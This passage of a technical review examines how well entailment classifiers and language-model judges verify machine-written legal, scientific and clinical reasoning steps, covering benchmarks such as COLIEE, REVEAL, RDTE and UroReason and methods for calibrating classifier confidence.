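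The winning system came closer to direct transfer than the DeBERTa model did. It used flan-alpaca-xxl, a general instruction-following model, without any COLIEE training. Its makers tried 56 prompts written for GLUE, a set of general language tests, and kept the one that worked best on past questions. The same run scored 64.9% on the 2019 examination and 80.2% on the 2020 one, so a single year's result is weak evidence of how well a system handles statutes.

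Later language models have done better. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025), which used large open models including Qwen and Llama, reports 82.2% on the 2023 questions and 86.2% on the 109 questions from 2024. These are the best results from several set-ups, and adding worked legal examples to the prompt did not consistently help. Goebel and colleagues had already warned that language models may have seen the exam questions and answers during training. Testing on a new exam instead of old questions avoids this problem. For 2025 the organisers supplied 1,206 training questions and 74 new test questions.

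### News reports of legal violations

LegalLens is the dataset here that includes text written by a language model by design. According to *LegalLens Shared Task 2024* (2024), the premises describe violations of the law taken from selected legal news articles, and a language model summarised and refined the key passages. The system must link each violation to a statute or a cause of action (a legal basis for suing), and may also identify people the violation harmed.

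Entailment means that the legal grounds directly support the violation, contradiction means that the two conflict, and neutral covers relationships that are "ambiguous or irrelevant". These labels describe whether facts match the law more than whether a conclusion follows from a premise, so a good score would not carry over directly to checking steps in legal reasoning. The neutral label also combines unrelated pairs with borderline ones, which are much harder for a checker to judge.

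In LegalLens a model rewrote the premise, but a classifier that checks steps in a chain of reasoning must also judge hypotheses written by a model. A classifier could therefore do well on LegalLens's tidy machine summaries and still accept a model's faulty conclusions.

### Contradictions in privacy policies

Brackin's study used an entailment classifier without legal fine-tuning to look for privacy policies that promise one thing and describe another. For example, a policy might say that the company doesn't sell personal data and elsewhere describe disclosing it to advertising partners. Language models broke each policy into short statements and sorted them into commitments and practices. A smaller DeBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI then scored pairs for contradiction. Pairs that scored at least 0.5 and had similar enough wording went to a panel of three language models, which decided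 by majority vote.

| | Policies from 2026 | Policies from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 123 | 115 |
| Pairs the classifier scored | 3,965 | 9,877 |
| Pairs it flagged as contradictions | 704 | 1,781 |
| Pairs sent to the panel | 293 | 663 |
| Pairs the panel confirmed | 32 | 79 |

The 293 pairs include 30 from an earlier run. The panel confirmed at least one contradiction for 12.2% of the companies in the 2026 set and 36.5% of those in the 2015 set. The two runs used different filters, so the difference doesn't show that policies have improved.

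The panel rejected about 88 to 89% of the pairs it saw. In a second run in August 2026, a panel of different language models judged every flagged pair and rejected 93% of those from the newer policies and 88% of those from the older ones. The classifier had given a contradiction score of 0.9997 to one pair in which Roblox, the games company, promises not to share video data and says it shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. Both statements can be true because they concern different data. SNLI's workers could nearly always assume that two sentences described the same thing, so the classifier may have learned to treat different statements about sharing as conflicting.

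These rejection rates don't measure the classifier's error rate, because the panel itself may be wrong. In an earlier pilot, which compared whole sections of policies, a single human reviewer judged 45 of 71 flagged pairs to be genuine contradictions and another 19 borderline. The panel accepted 14. The classifier's precision was about 63% by the reviewer's standard and 20% by the panel's. No legal expert has determined which is more accurate, and Brackin acknowledges that the panel's precision is unknown.

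The classifier also missed contradictions in the pilot. Of the 126 pairs that the panel confirmed, 112 had scored below the classifier's threshold, many of them exactly 0. The length of the sections may have contributed, since SNLI pairs single sentences. The definition of contradiction may matter more. Brackin counts a pair as contradictory when a practice undermines the impression that a promise gives, even if both statements are literally true, while MultiNLI workers wrote sentences that were definitely incorrect. A classifier that follows the narrower definition would miss many of Brackin's cases even if it applied that definition correctly.

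### Legal arguments that a model writes

None of these studies tests an entailment classifier on the steps of a legal argument written by a language model. People wrote the hypotheses in ContractNLI and the examination statements in COLIEE. Brackin's classifier processed machine-written sentences, but they restate a policy without drawing conclusions from it.

The closest evidence is an informal trial in which Goebel and colleagues gave ChatGPT COLIEE questions and asked for the main points behind each answer. Sometimes the yes-or-no answer was right but the supporting points were wrong or irrelevant. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the points the researchers checked by hand were correct. They did not report how many explanations were faulty.

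An entailment classifier could miss two of the faults they describe. Some explanations nearly repeated the statement in the question. If the question is part of the premise, the classifier would accept the repetition because it follows trivially, even though it proves nothing. Other explanations did not account for parts of the law introduced by phrases like "except listed below". ContractNLI's classifier was weakest where exceptions changed the answer, so a checker of this kind might miss the same exceptions.

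## What happens when the sentence is a reasoning step written by a language model?

To test a checker on real reasoning steps, people have to label each step of a model's argument. Researchers have done this for general-knowledge questions, school science and one branch of medicine. An entailment classifier can be very good at telling whether a source text supports a step but poor at telling whether the step follows from the ones before it. In the second task, its main error is rejecting sound steps. Language models that judge the steps directly tend to accept faulty ones.

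### Checking against a source and checking against earlier steps

REVEAL is the dataset of labelled reasoning steps from *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Three language models (GPT-3, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2) answered 704 questions step by step. The questions include yes-or-no puzzles ("Would a black widow have use for peaches?"), two-step questions about Wikipedia articles, sports trivia and rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The main part of REVEAL has 1,002 answers, with 3,360 steps in total.

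Five annotators labelled each answer. If a step stated a fact, they compared it with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. If it drew an inference, they assumed that all the facts stated so far were true and judged only the inference. An answer that gets the population of Texas wrong can therefore still contain a correct inference about whether Texas is larger than California.

REVEAL compared an entailment classifier with four larger language models prompted with worked examples. The classifier was a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, SciTail and two fact-checking sets, FEVER and VitaminC. It was the best at judging whether a Wikipedia paragraph fully supports a step, with a macro F1 of 88.4 against 85.9 for the runner-up, PaLM-2-L. But it was the worst at judging whether a step follows from earlier steps, with a macro F1 of 47.3. A checker that accepted every inference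 would score about 44 to 46.

Macro F1 does not show which mistakes the classifier made, but the separate F1 scores for sound and unsound steps do. Let *a* be the share of all steps that are sound and accepted, and *b* the share that are unsound and rejected. Then

F1 (sound) = 2a / (1 + a − b)

F1 (unsound) = 2b / (1 + b − a)

The classifier's published scores of 0.576 and 0.371 give *a* ≈ 0.34 and *b* ≈ 0.15. Dividing these by the shares of sound and unsound steps gives the acceptance and rejection rates. One REVEAL table puts the sound steps at 80% of the total and the dataset's own counts imply 85%, so each rate below is a range:

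| Judge of inferences | Macro F1 | Sound steps accepted (%) | Unsound steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment classifier | 47.3 | 40–43 | 75–100 |
| GPT-3 | 59.4 | 85–91 | 26–35 |
| Flan-UL2 | 59.4 | 82–87 | 31–41 |
| Flan-PaLM | 68.6 | 90–95 | 37–49 |
| PaLM-2-L | 77.6 | 83–88 | 70–94 |

The classifier accepted only about four in ten sound inferences, but it caught at least three quarters of the unsound ones. GPT-3 accepted nearly all the sound inferences but missed most of the unsound ones. The classifier has the lowest macro F1, but its balanced F1 would be 0.55 to 0.58, compared with 0.41 to 0.50 for GPT-3.

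The REVEAL team concluded that training on simple factual claims does not prepare a classifier for complex logical structures, but there may be a simpler explanation. The prompt they published for this task puts only the earlier steps in the premise and leaves out the question. One question in the dataset's style asks whether a sentence about Yoan Moncada beating the buzzer is plausible. The answer runs "Yoan Moncada is a baseball player", then "Beating out the buzzer is part of basketball", then "So the answer is no". Without the question, the first two steps do not entail that the answer is no, and a classifier that labels the last step as not entailed is right. All 1,002 answers end with a step stating the final answer, so steps like this may make up a large part of the 1,250 inferences. If the classifier received the same input as the language models, much of its strictness could come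 from the missing question. The language models also lacked the question but seem to have guessed at what was missing.

The annotators also judged something weaker than entailment. They had to say whether the inference was "consistent with the previous steps", and a step can be consistent with earlier steps without following from them.

The classifier's results were quite different when it checked steps against a source. By the same calculation, it accepted 90 to 92% of the pairs in which the paragraph fully supported the step and rejected 90 to 91% of the rest. The conditions favoured it, because FEVER consists of claims to check against Wikipedia and a separate model had already replaced the pronouns in each step with names. Even so, the task closely resembles how developers use these classifiers to check a generated claim against a document.

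The REVEAL team examined 40 steps that no retrieved paragraph supported, and 21 of them were true. In 13 of those, the paragraph was relevant but the reader needed one more fact, such as what the abbreviation "ACM" stands for.

Agreement among annotators was modest for the labels used in all these scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. The team moved the 18% of answers with the least agreement to a separate set and did not score any model on them, so the published results come from the clearer cases.

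REVEAL's results support checking reasoning step by step. Combining PaLM-2-L's verdicts on individual steps, instead of having it judge the whole answer at once, raised its macro F1 from 61.9 to 76.4. The same change raised GPT-3's from 35.6 to 71.9.

### Sound steps that classifiers reject

The same strictness appears in a second comparison. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, turned ten existing datasets into a single yes-or-no task, whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Many of the premises run to several sentences, and in two of the datasets the premise is an explanation of the hypothesis. One of the models they tested was a RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI. People answered the same questions, on 100 pairs from each dataset. The scores are macro F1:

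| Test pairs | RoBERTa | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| FEVER | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ANLI | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Five reading-comprehension sets (average) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Entailer (science explanations) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| ECQA (commonsense explanations) | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Every judge scores low in the last row, mostly because of the metric. Sanyal and colleagues used only ECQA's explanations of correct answers, so every pair in the set seems to be sound. When a test set has no unsound pairs, the F1 for that class is zero, and macro F1 cannot exceed 0.5 once a judge has rejected anything. A judge that accepts a share *r* of the pairs gets a macro F1 of r / (1 + r). RoBERTa's 0.37 then means it accepted about 59% of the explanations, and GPT-4's 0.48 means it accepted about 92%.

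People wrote ECQA's explanations, so machine authorship doesn't explain why RoBERTa rejected them. The explanations are about everyday life and leave obvious facts unsaid, and the rejections fit the result of Havaldar and colleagues, whose classifiers accepted only about half of the entailments that a reader has to infer. RoBERTa's scores on the reading-comprehension sets also suggest that it rejects too much. Most hypotheses in those sets are wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and a judge that rejected every hypothesis would score about 0.43 if one answer in four were right. RoBERTa scored between 0.41 and 0.46 on three of the five sets.

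Strict deduction has the same problem even when a logic solver does the checking. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate each step of a generated argument into a logical formula, and a solver then tested whether the formula followed from the earlier ones. If it did not, the language model proposed extra premises from the source document or common sense, and the solver checked again. For example, the statement that Charlie was born in 2005 implies that he is at most 18 in 2023 only with the added premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

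Few arguments survived without such additions. These are the results for tax-law questions and for biomedical questions with research abstracts as the source:

| | Tax law | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that passed without added premises (%) | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Arguments that passed with added premises (%) | 15.2 | 25.3 |
| Correct final answers among those that passed (%) | 87.0 | 84.3 |
| Correct final answers among all arguments (%) | 80.0 | 81.4 |

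Many more arguments passed once premises were added, but about 85% of the tax arguments still failed, and most of those had reached the right answer. Some may have reached it through bad reasoning. The study has no human labels for individual steps, so it can't show how many of the rejections were deserved. The quality of the added premises also depends on the model that proposed them. A second language model judged 84% of the commonsense premises in the tax arguments acceptable.

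A strict checker can still be useful if it only has to rank arguments. Sanyal and colleagues had language models write several chains of reasoning for each question, then used a verifier to score how well each chain supported its own answer. They took a majority vote among the answers of the five highest-scoring chains. This raised accuracy by 6% on average across three multiple-choice datasets and four models, and by about 1.7% for ChatGPT, the strongest. Their verifier was a larger model, Flan-T5, trained further on ANLI, ECQA and a reading-comprehension set. It tested only consistency, so a chain that reasoned correctly from a false fact could pass.

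### How demanding the labels are

RoBERTa's score of 0.87 on the Entailer science explanations is encouraging because it is close to the human score and the classifier was not trained on that set. But the labels used to compute it are loose, and only part of the data is machine-written.

The sound examples come largely from EntailmentBank, where every inference is valid. To get faulty ones, *Entailer* describes running an early version of the system on wrong answers to science questions and asking crowdworkers to judge the resulting proofs. One proof argues that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid but a premise is false, so the crowdworkers labelled premises and inferences separately. Because a machine wrote most of the faulty inferences but many of the sound ones came from EntailmentBank, a classifier trained on this data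 could learn to recognise the machine's style instead of bad reasoning. RoBERTa could not have learned that clue, but its score still combines results on inferences from both sources.

In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) argue that such labels vary because annotators were asked only whether the reasoning "goes wrong". When annotators judged proofs from Entailer, pairs of labels agreed 70% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. Weir and his co-authors wrote a more detailed protocol based on three criteria from informal logic: whether each premise is relevant, whether it is acceptable, and whether the premises together are sufficient. Their dataset, RDTE, has 79% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.53.

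For the RDTE dataset, GPT-4 or ChatGPT received a statement, usually an answer to a question, and wrote two or three premises intended to prove it. The dataset has 267 of these arguments about school science and 775 about facts from Wikipedia. Four of the researchers scored the arguments, two for each argument. They rated each criterion from 1 to 5, guided by more than 30 specific conditions, and a sufficiency score of 4 or 5 counts as entailment. Only 27% of the arguments reached that score.

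Failed arguments can look plausible. In one, the conclusion was that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The premises were that the canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, that erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three premises are true, but they do not show that erosion caused the widening, so the argument scored 2.

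Weir and colleagues used F0.5, which weights precision more heavily than recall because one bad inference can send an automated proof search down many useless paths:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

| Judge | School science | Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made NLI classifier | 45 | 44 |
| Entailer's verifier (11 billion parameters) | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4 with the protocol and examples | 59 | 53 |
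| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's labels | 66 | 56 |

A checker that accepted every argument would score about 32 if 27% of the arguments in each subject were sound. The ready-made classifier scores higher, but not by a wide margin, even though it was trained on about 600 datasets, including school-science questions from the same source. GPT-4 accepted 90% of the sound science arguments, but 45% of the arguments it accepted were unsound.

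The classifier's score is low partly because RDTE defines the task differently. Entailment classification takes the premises as true. RDTE marks a science argument down for a false premise, and 28% of the science arguments had at least one. It also lowers the score for irrelevant premises, which 49% of all arguments contained, even though adding an irrelevant premise to a valid argument leaves it valid. A classifier could therefore label many of these arguments correctly by MultiNLI's standard and still be marked wrong. RDTE's standard is close to what someone checking an explanation would want, though.

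The last row of the table shows that a small model can learn this standard. The RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's judgements was more precise than GPT-4 (68% against 55% on school science) but found only 57% of the sound arguments. Weir and colleagues used two models trained in this way to filter inferences in a question-answering system, and its accuracy on school-science questions rose from 72.8% to 79.2%. The quality of its explanations also rose, but GPT-4 had both scored them and supplied the training labels, so that improvement may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4.

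### Language models as judges of clinical reasoning

School science and trivia are easy subjects for a language model, but Kohli and colleagues built UroReason from 40 real cases in paediatric urology, which they say makes up very little of a language model's training data. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Think, read each case, recommended the next clinical step and explained its reasoning. The researchers split the explanations at punctuation marks into 305 steps. These average 40 words, so one step may contain several claims.

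Two physicians, a senior paediatric urologist with over 25 years of experience and a junior colleague, labelled the steps. They read each one as if another clinician had written it. They marked 160 as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, a label for statements that were vague, overconfident or only partly true. Kohli and colleagues count both incorrect and uncertain steps as bad, because a partly true statement can still mislead a doctor.

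Eight language models then judged the steps directly. The final column is the average of the two rates:

| Direct judge | Good steps accepted (TPR) | Bad steps rejected (TNR) | Balanced F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
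| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Qwen3-30B accepted 96% of the good steps and 96% of the bad ones, so its verdicts didn't help distinguish them. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted about 59% of the bad steps. If a doctor read only the steps Sonnet accepted, 37% of them would be bad, compared with 48% of all the steps.

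The judges' instructions probably lowered these rejection rates. The prompt defined an incorrect step as one that was clinically inappropriate, unsupported, contradicted by the case or logically inconsistent. It did not mention vague or partly true statements, which make up 71 of the 145 bad steps. A judge that rejected the other 74 and none of these 71 would have a rejection rate of 0.51. Every judge fell below that, so the wording can't explain all of the leniency, but it makes the gap between 0.41 and a perfect score less worrying than it looks.

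The same models did better on mathematics. Kohli and colleagues tested them on 916 steps from 100 Olympiad-level solutions in the Hard2Verify benchmark, and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached a balanced F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.43 on the urology steps. But the labelling rules also differed between the two sets, and partly true steps are common in medicine but rarer in proofs.

These models are much newer than the judges in REVEAL and RDTE, which date from 2022 and 2023, but they still accept most bad clinical steps. Three of the four commercial ones are small, cheap versions of their makers' models, so larger ones may do better.

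### Building a verdict from small judgements

Kohli and colleagues propose giving the language model a narrower job. It is given one or two earlier statements and one later step, and labels the relation between them using their four labels (entailment, implied, neutral or contradiction). The prompt instructs the model not to rely on shared words or assume that a step is correct because it appears later in the argument. A fixed algorithm then combines the labels into a verdict on each step.

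The algorithm works backwards from the step, looking for a group of one or two earlier statements that supports it. One such group is enough, but every statement in the group must also have support, and so on back to the description of the case. The algorithm ignores merely implied support when the nearest supporting statement is three or more steps back. A step with no supporting group is an *orphan*, and a step whose supporting groups all fail further back is *unsupported*. Both count as rejections.

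In the varicocele case, the model recommended reassuring the patient. That recommendation depended on two earlier steps, that the varicocele was mild and relevant and that an emergency was unlikely. The case description supported the first step. The algorithm found no support for the second, so it rejected both that step, which the physicians had marked as correct, and the recommendation, which they had marked as wrong.

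Four of the eight models served as labellers. The results on the urology steps were:

| Model labelling the relations | Good steps accepted (TPR) | Bad steps rejected (TNR) | Balanced F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

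Balanced F1 rises for all four models, by 0.47 for Qwen3-30B. Kohli and colleagues present this as a more reliable signal than direct judging, and it is at least less lopsided. But the method gains its higher rejection rate by rejecting nearly half of the good steps, and accepting steps by coin toss would give a balanced F1 of 0.50. With about 150 steps of each kind, the margin of error on each rate would be roughly 8 percentage points if the steps were independent, but it is somewhat wider because steps from the same case are related.

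The audit does less well on balanced accuracy, which does not penalise lopsidedness. The score barely changes for GPT-OSS-120B and falls from 0.61 to 0.56 for Gemma 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a direct judge scores 0.65, higher than every version of the audit. Of the steps that the best version accepts, 38% are bad, compared with 37% for Sonnet, though the audit accepts far fewer steps. For most of these models, the method changes how strict the checker is more than how well it tells good steps from bad. Only Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest direct judges, clearly gain on both measures. On the mathematics, the audit's balanced F1 was 0.60 to 0.68, and GPT-OSS-120B did better judging directly (0.68 against 0.63).

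Most of the rejected urology steps were orphans, meaning they had no supporting group. Depending on the labeller, 38 to 46% of the urology steps were orphans and only 6 to 10% were unsupported. In the mathematics, orphans and unsupported steps were about equally common. Kohli and colleagues take this as a sign that clinical reasoning fails through unanchored claims and mathematical reasoning through broken chains.

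Another reading is that many clinical steps are not meant to follow from earlier ones. "Varicoceles can occasionally cause dull aching pain" is a medical fact and should be checked against a textbook. In REVEAL, 59% of the steps were of this kind, and annotators were never asked to judge whether they followed from anything. A checker that looks only inside the argument will reject such steps whether or not they are true. Kohli and colleagues say that their labels describe support within the argument, not factual truth, but the physicians judged clinical soundness, so their judgments were bound to disagree with the labels.

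UroReason provides little evidence about small entailment classifiers, because large language models supplied all its labels. Kohli and colleagues plan to train smaller NLI models for this task.

### Does it matter that a machine wrote the step?

None of these studies compares steps written by people with steps written by a model on the same subject and under the same labelling rules, so the evidence on the effect of authorship is indirect. For a direct comparison, physicians could, for example, write their own explanations of the 40 urology cases, and colleagues could label them under the existing guidelines.

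Most of the evidence suggests that machine authorship alone does little harm to an entailment classifier. In REVEAL, the T5 classifier accepted about 90% of sound steps when it checked them against Wikipedia and about 40% when it checked them against earlier reasoning. The same three language models wrote both sets of steps, so something other than authorship must account for the difference. The results on WANLI, whose pairs came from crowdworkers working with a language model, agree with this. RoBERTa, trained only on sentences written by people, scored 0.81 on WANLI and 0.67 on ANLI, even though its training data included ANLI.

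Both results are limited because the tasks resembled the Wikipedia claims and short sentence pairs that the classifiers learned from. Neither shows how the classifiers respond to the errors a model makes in a long clinical argument. GPT-4o's leniency on FactEHR, where models wrote about half of the hypotheses, is a reason for caution.

Language models used as judges may also prefer text like their own. Kohli and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a preference, and in their results the most lenient judge of the Qwen-written steps was another Qwen model, Qwen3-30B. But that model was also the most lenient of the four open models on the mathematics, so it may be lenient in general.

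Authorship also affects the share of steps that are faulty, which makes the scores hard to compare. About 15 to 20% of the inferences in REVEAL were unsound, 48% of the steps in UroReason were bad, and 73% of the arguments in RDTE failed.

For scientific steps, the closest direct tests are the ready-made classifier on RDTE and RoBERTa on the Entailer explanations, and both use school science. In medicine, UroReason includes step labels but no small classifier, and the MedNLI-trained model that agreed poorly with doctors was tested on citations. In law, Feng and colleagues checked generated tax arguments with a logic solver but had no step labels to check the solver against. None of these studies takes a classifier trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, runs it on a model's research, clinical or legal reasoning, and compares its outputs with expert labels for each step. If REVEAL and ECQA are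 a guide, such a classifier would reject many sound steps, because technical arguments leave even more unstated than everyday ones.

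## Can the classifier's scores be trusted outside its training data?

A classifier that rejects too many sound steps can still be useful if its scores are informative. A developer could lower the acceptance threshold, or let the classifier decide the clear cases and send the rest to an expert. Both plans require that steps scored 0.9 be sound more often than steps scored 0.6, and it helps if 90% of the steps scored 0.9 are sound. On unfamiliar text, the scores are usually too high. The standard correction brings them closer to the actual share of sound steps but hardly improves the classifier's ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones.

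### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence *p*, a share *p* are right:

P(ŷ = y | ĉ = p) = p

Here ŷ is the predicted label, y is the correct label, and ĉ is the confidence, meaning the highest of the three label probabilities. No test set has enough predictions at exactly 0.83 to check this directly, so researchers sort predictions by confidence into bins, usually ten of equal width. A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident one fall below it.

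The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It multiplies the gap in each bin by the bin's share of the predictions and adds up the results:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Take 100 invented predictions that fall into three bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
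| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.045 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.13, or 13 points.

ECE has two weaknesses for checking steps. It is an average, so a low value doesn't guarantee that scores just above the acceptance threshold are accurate. It is also calculated from the probability of the top-scoring label, while a step verifier uses only the entailment probability. Accuracy can differ considerably between labels. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) reports that a BERT model trained on DNLI, a set of dialogue pairs, was 94% accurate for entailment, 91% for contradiction and 76% for neutral. If one bin mixes overconfident neutral predictions with underconfident entailment predictions, the two errors can cancel, and ECE won't reflect either.

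### Temperature scaling

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax. Dividing the logits 4, 1 and 0 by 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the top probability from 0.94 to 0.74 and raises the other two to 0.16 and 0.10. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The order of the labels never changes, so the classifier's predictions and accuracy stay the same.

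One finds *T* by trying values on labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on and keeping the value that fits best. Fitting this single number takes far fewer labels than training the classifier further.

Temperature scaling also does little for a checker that only compares scores with a threshold. With two labels, a temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75, so a threshold of 0.90 before scaling accepts the same steps as a threshold of 0.75 afterwards. With three labels, scaling can swap the order of steps whose scores are close, but it adds no information about them. It does make the scores usable as probabilities.

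### From SNLI to MultiNLI

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained four models on SNLI and measured ECE on both SNLI and MultiNLI, averaging over five training runs. Decomposable Attention and ESIM are older networks without BERT's pre-training. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, MultiNLI | ECE, SNLI | ECE, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
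| Decomposable Attention | 84.6 | 57.1 | 1.02 | 8.79 |
| ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.33 | 12.78 |
| BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.54 | 7.03 |
| RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.93 | 3.62 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for every model, though much less for RoBERTa than for ESIM. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so BERT's average confidence fell from at least 87.5% on SNLI to at most 80.6% on the less familiar MultiNLI. It was still overconfident on MultiNLI, since the temperature that calibrated it best there was 1.41, and temperatures above 1 lower confidence.

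Scaling cut the error on MultiNLI to 3.61 for BERT and 1.46 for RoBERTa. Desai and Durrett say they chose the temperature on SNLI, but they also list a separate temperature for each new dataset, so it is unclear which they used. Their results on another task suggest it was the SNLI one. In that task, a model picks the most likely continuation of a sentence from four options, and the new dataset, HellaSWAG, is a version built to fool such models. BERT's best temperature was 0.99 on the original data and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, and scaling changed its error on HellaSWAG from 12.62 to 12.83. A temperature of 0.99 would have about that effect, while 3.61 should have lowered the error a great deal. The scaled MultiNLI figures therefore seem to need no labels from the new domain.

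On the two tasks, a temperature fitted on one dataset worked better on another when accuracy fell less. BERT's accuracy fell by 16.5 points between SNLI and MultiNLI, and the best temperature rose only from 1.20 to 1.41. On the continuation task, accuracy fell by 45 points and the best temperature more than tripled. The older SNLI-trained networks were about 40 points less accurate on clinical notes than on SNLI, so a temperature fitted on SNLI may be far too low for them on those notes.

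Label smoothing changes the training target for the right label from 1 to 0.9 and for each of the other two from 0 to 0.05, so that the classifier isn't trained to be certain. Desai and Durrett recommend it for unfamiliar text, but most of their evidence comes from the other two tasks. On MultiNLI, it lowered BERT's calibration error to 3.74, no better than temperature scaling did, and raised RoBERTa's to 4.50. On SNLI itself, it raised BERT's error from 2.54 to 7.12.

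### Training methods that followed

Later researchers reused the same SNLI-to-MultiNLI test to compare ways of training better-calibrated classifiers. *Mixup* creates extra training examples by blending pairs of existing ones and their labels, so a blend of 70% entailment and 30% neutral has a target of 0.7 and 0.3. Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, found that blending random pairs made raw calibration much worse. Their version splits the training set into easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn halves, then blends each example with the most similar and the least similar one from the other half.

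Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction. They add a training penalty when a wrongly classified example has stronger word contributions, weighted by confidence, than a correctly classified one. They reason that a classifier without strong evidence for any label should not be confident.

These are the ECE figures on MultiNLI after training on SNLI:

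| Training method | BERT | BERT, scaled | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.62 | 1.46 |
| Label smoothing | 3.74 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| Random mixup | 19.51 | 3.56 | 16.85 | 5.65 |
| Guided mixup (Park and Caragea) | 2.73 | 3.50 | 1.41 | 1.18 |
| Word contributions (Li and colleagues) | 2.65 | 1.59 | 1.57 | 1.01 |

The improvements look large, but results vary widely between training runs. The standard deviation over five runs was 2.5 points for guided mixup with BERT, nearly as large as its average error of 2.73. For standard RoBERTa it was 3.2 points, with an average error of 3.62. The ranking of the better methods is therefore uncertain. Standard training with scaling does about as well as either newer method for RoBERTa.

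On MultiNLI, BERT misclassified about one pair in four with all three training methods. Its accuracy was 73.5% with standard training, 73.5% with guided mixup and 73.8% with the word-contribution penalty.

### Smaller classifiers are more overconfident on new text

Small size is one of the attractions of entailment classifiers, but it makes their scores less reliable on new text. Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, trained six models related to BERT on SNLI and tested them on MultiNLI, choosing the temperature on SNLI. These are four of the six, in percent:

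| Layers | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, scaled | Accuracy with label smoothing | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.7 | 19.64 | 18.34 | 56.6 | 3.65 |
| 4 (narrower version) | 56.6 | 15.61 | 12.92 | 61.8 | 6.17 |
| 8 | 63.1 | 15.43 | 9.38 | 66.8 | 6.91 |
| 12 (BERT-base) | 69.9 | 7.25 | 4.06 | 71.4 | 4.98 |

On SNLI, the two-layer model and BERT-base had similar expected calibration errors (ECE), at 2.61 and 2.70. On MultiNLI, the two-layer model's ECE was nearly three times BERT-base's, and scaling with the temperature fitted on SNLI barely reduced it. Testing only on SNLI would not have revealed this gap.

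Label smoothing worked much better for the small models, cutting the two-layer model's expected calibration error (ECE) to 3.65 and raising its accuracy by 9 points. But a classifier that is right 57% of the time can have a low ECE by reporting confidence near 0.57, and it would still be wrong too often for a developer to use it to check anything important.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI, and also studied two other tasks. Calibration worsened out of domain for all five kinds of model they tried, and the larger version of each was better calibrated there than the smaller one. They also compared temperature scaling with three adjustments that need more computation. Averaging several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off helped less than temperature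 scaling, and averaging the predictions of five separately trained copies helped less still. A probabilistic final layer made calibration worse.

### Honest scores that don't separate right from wrong

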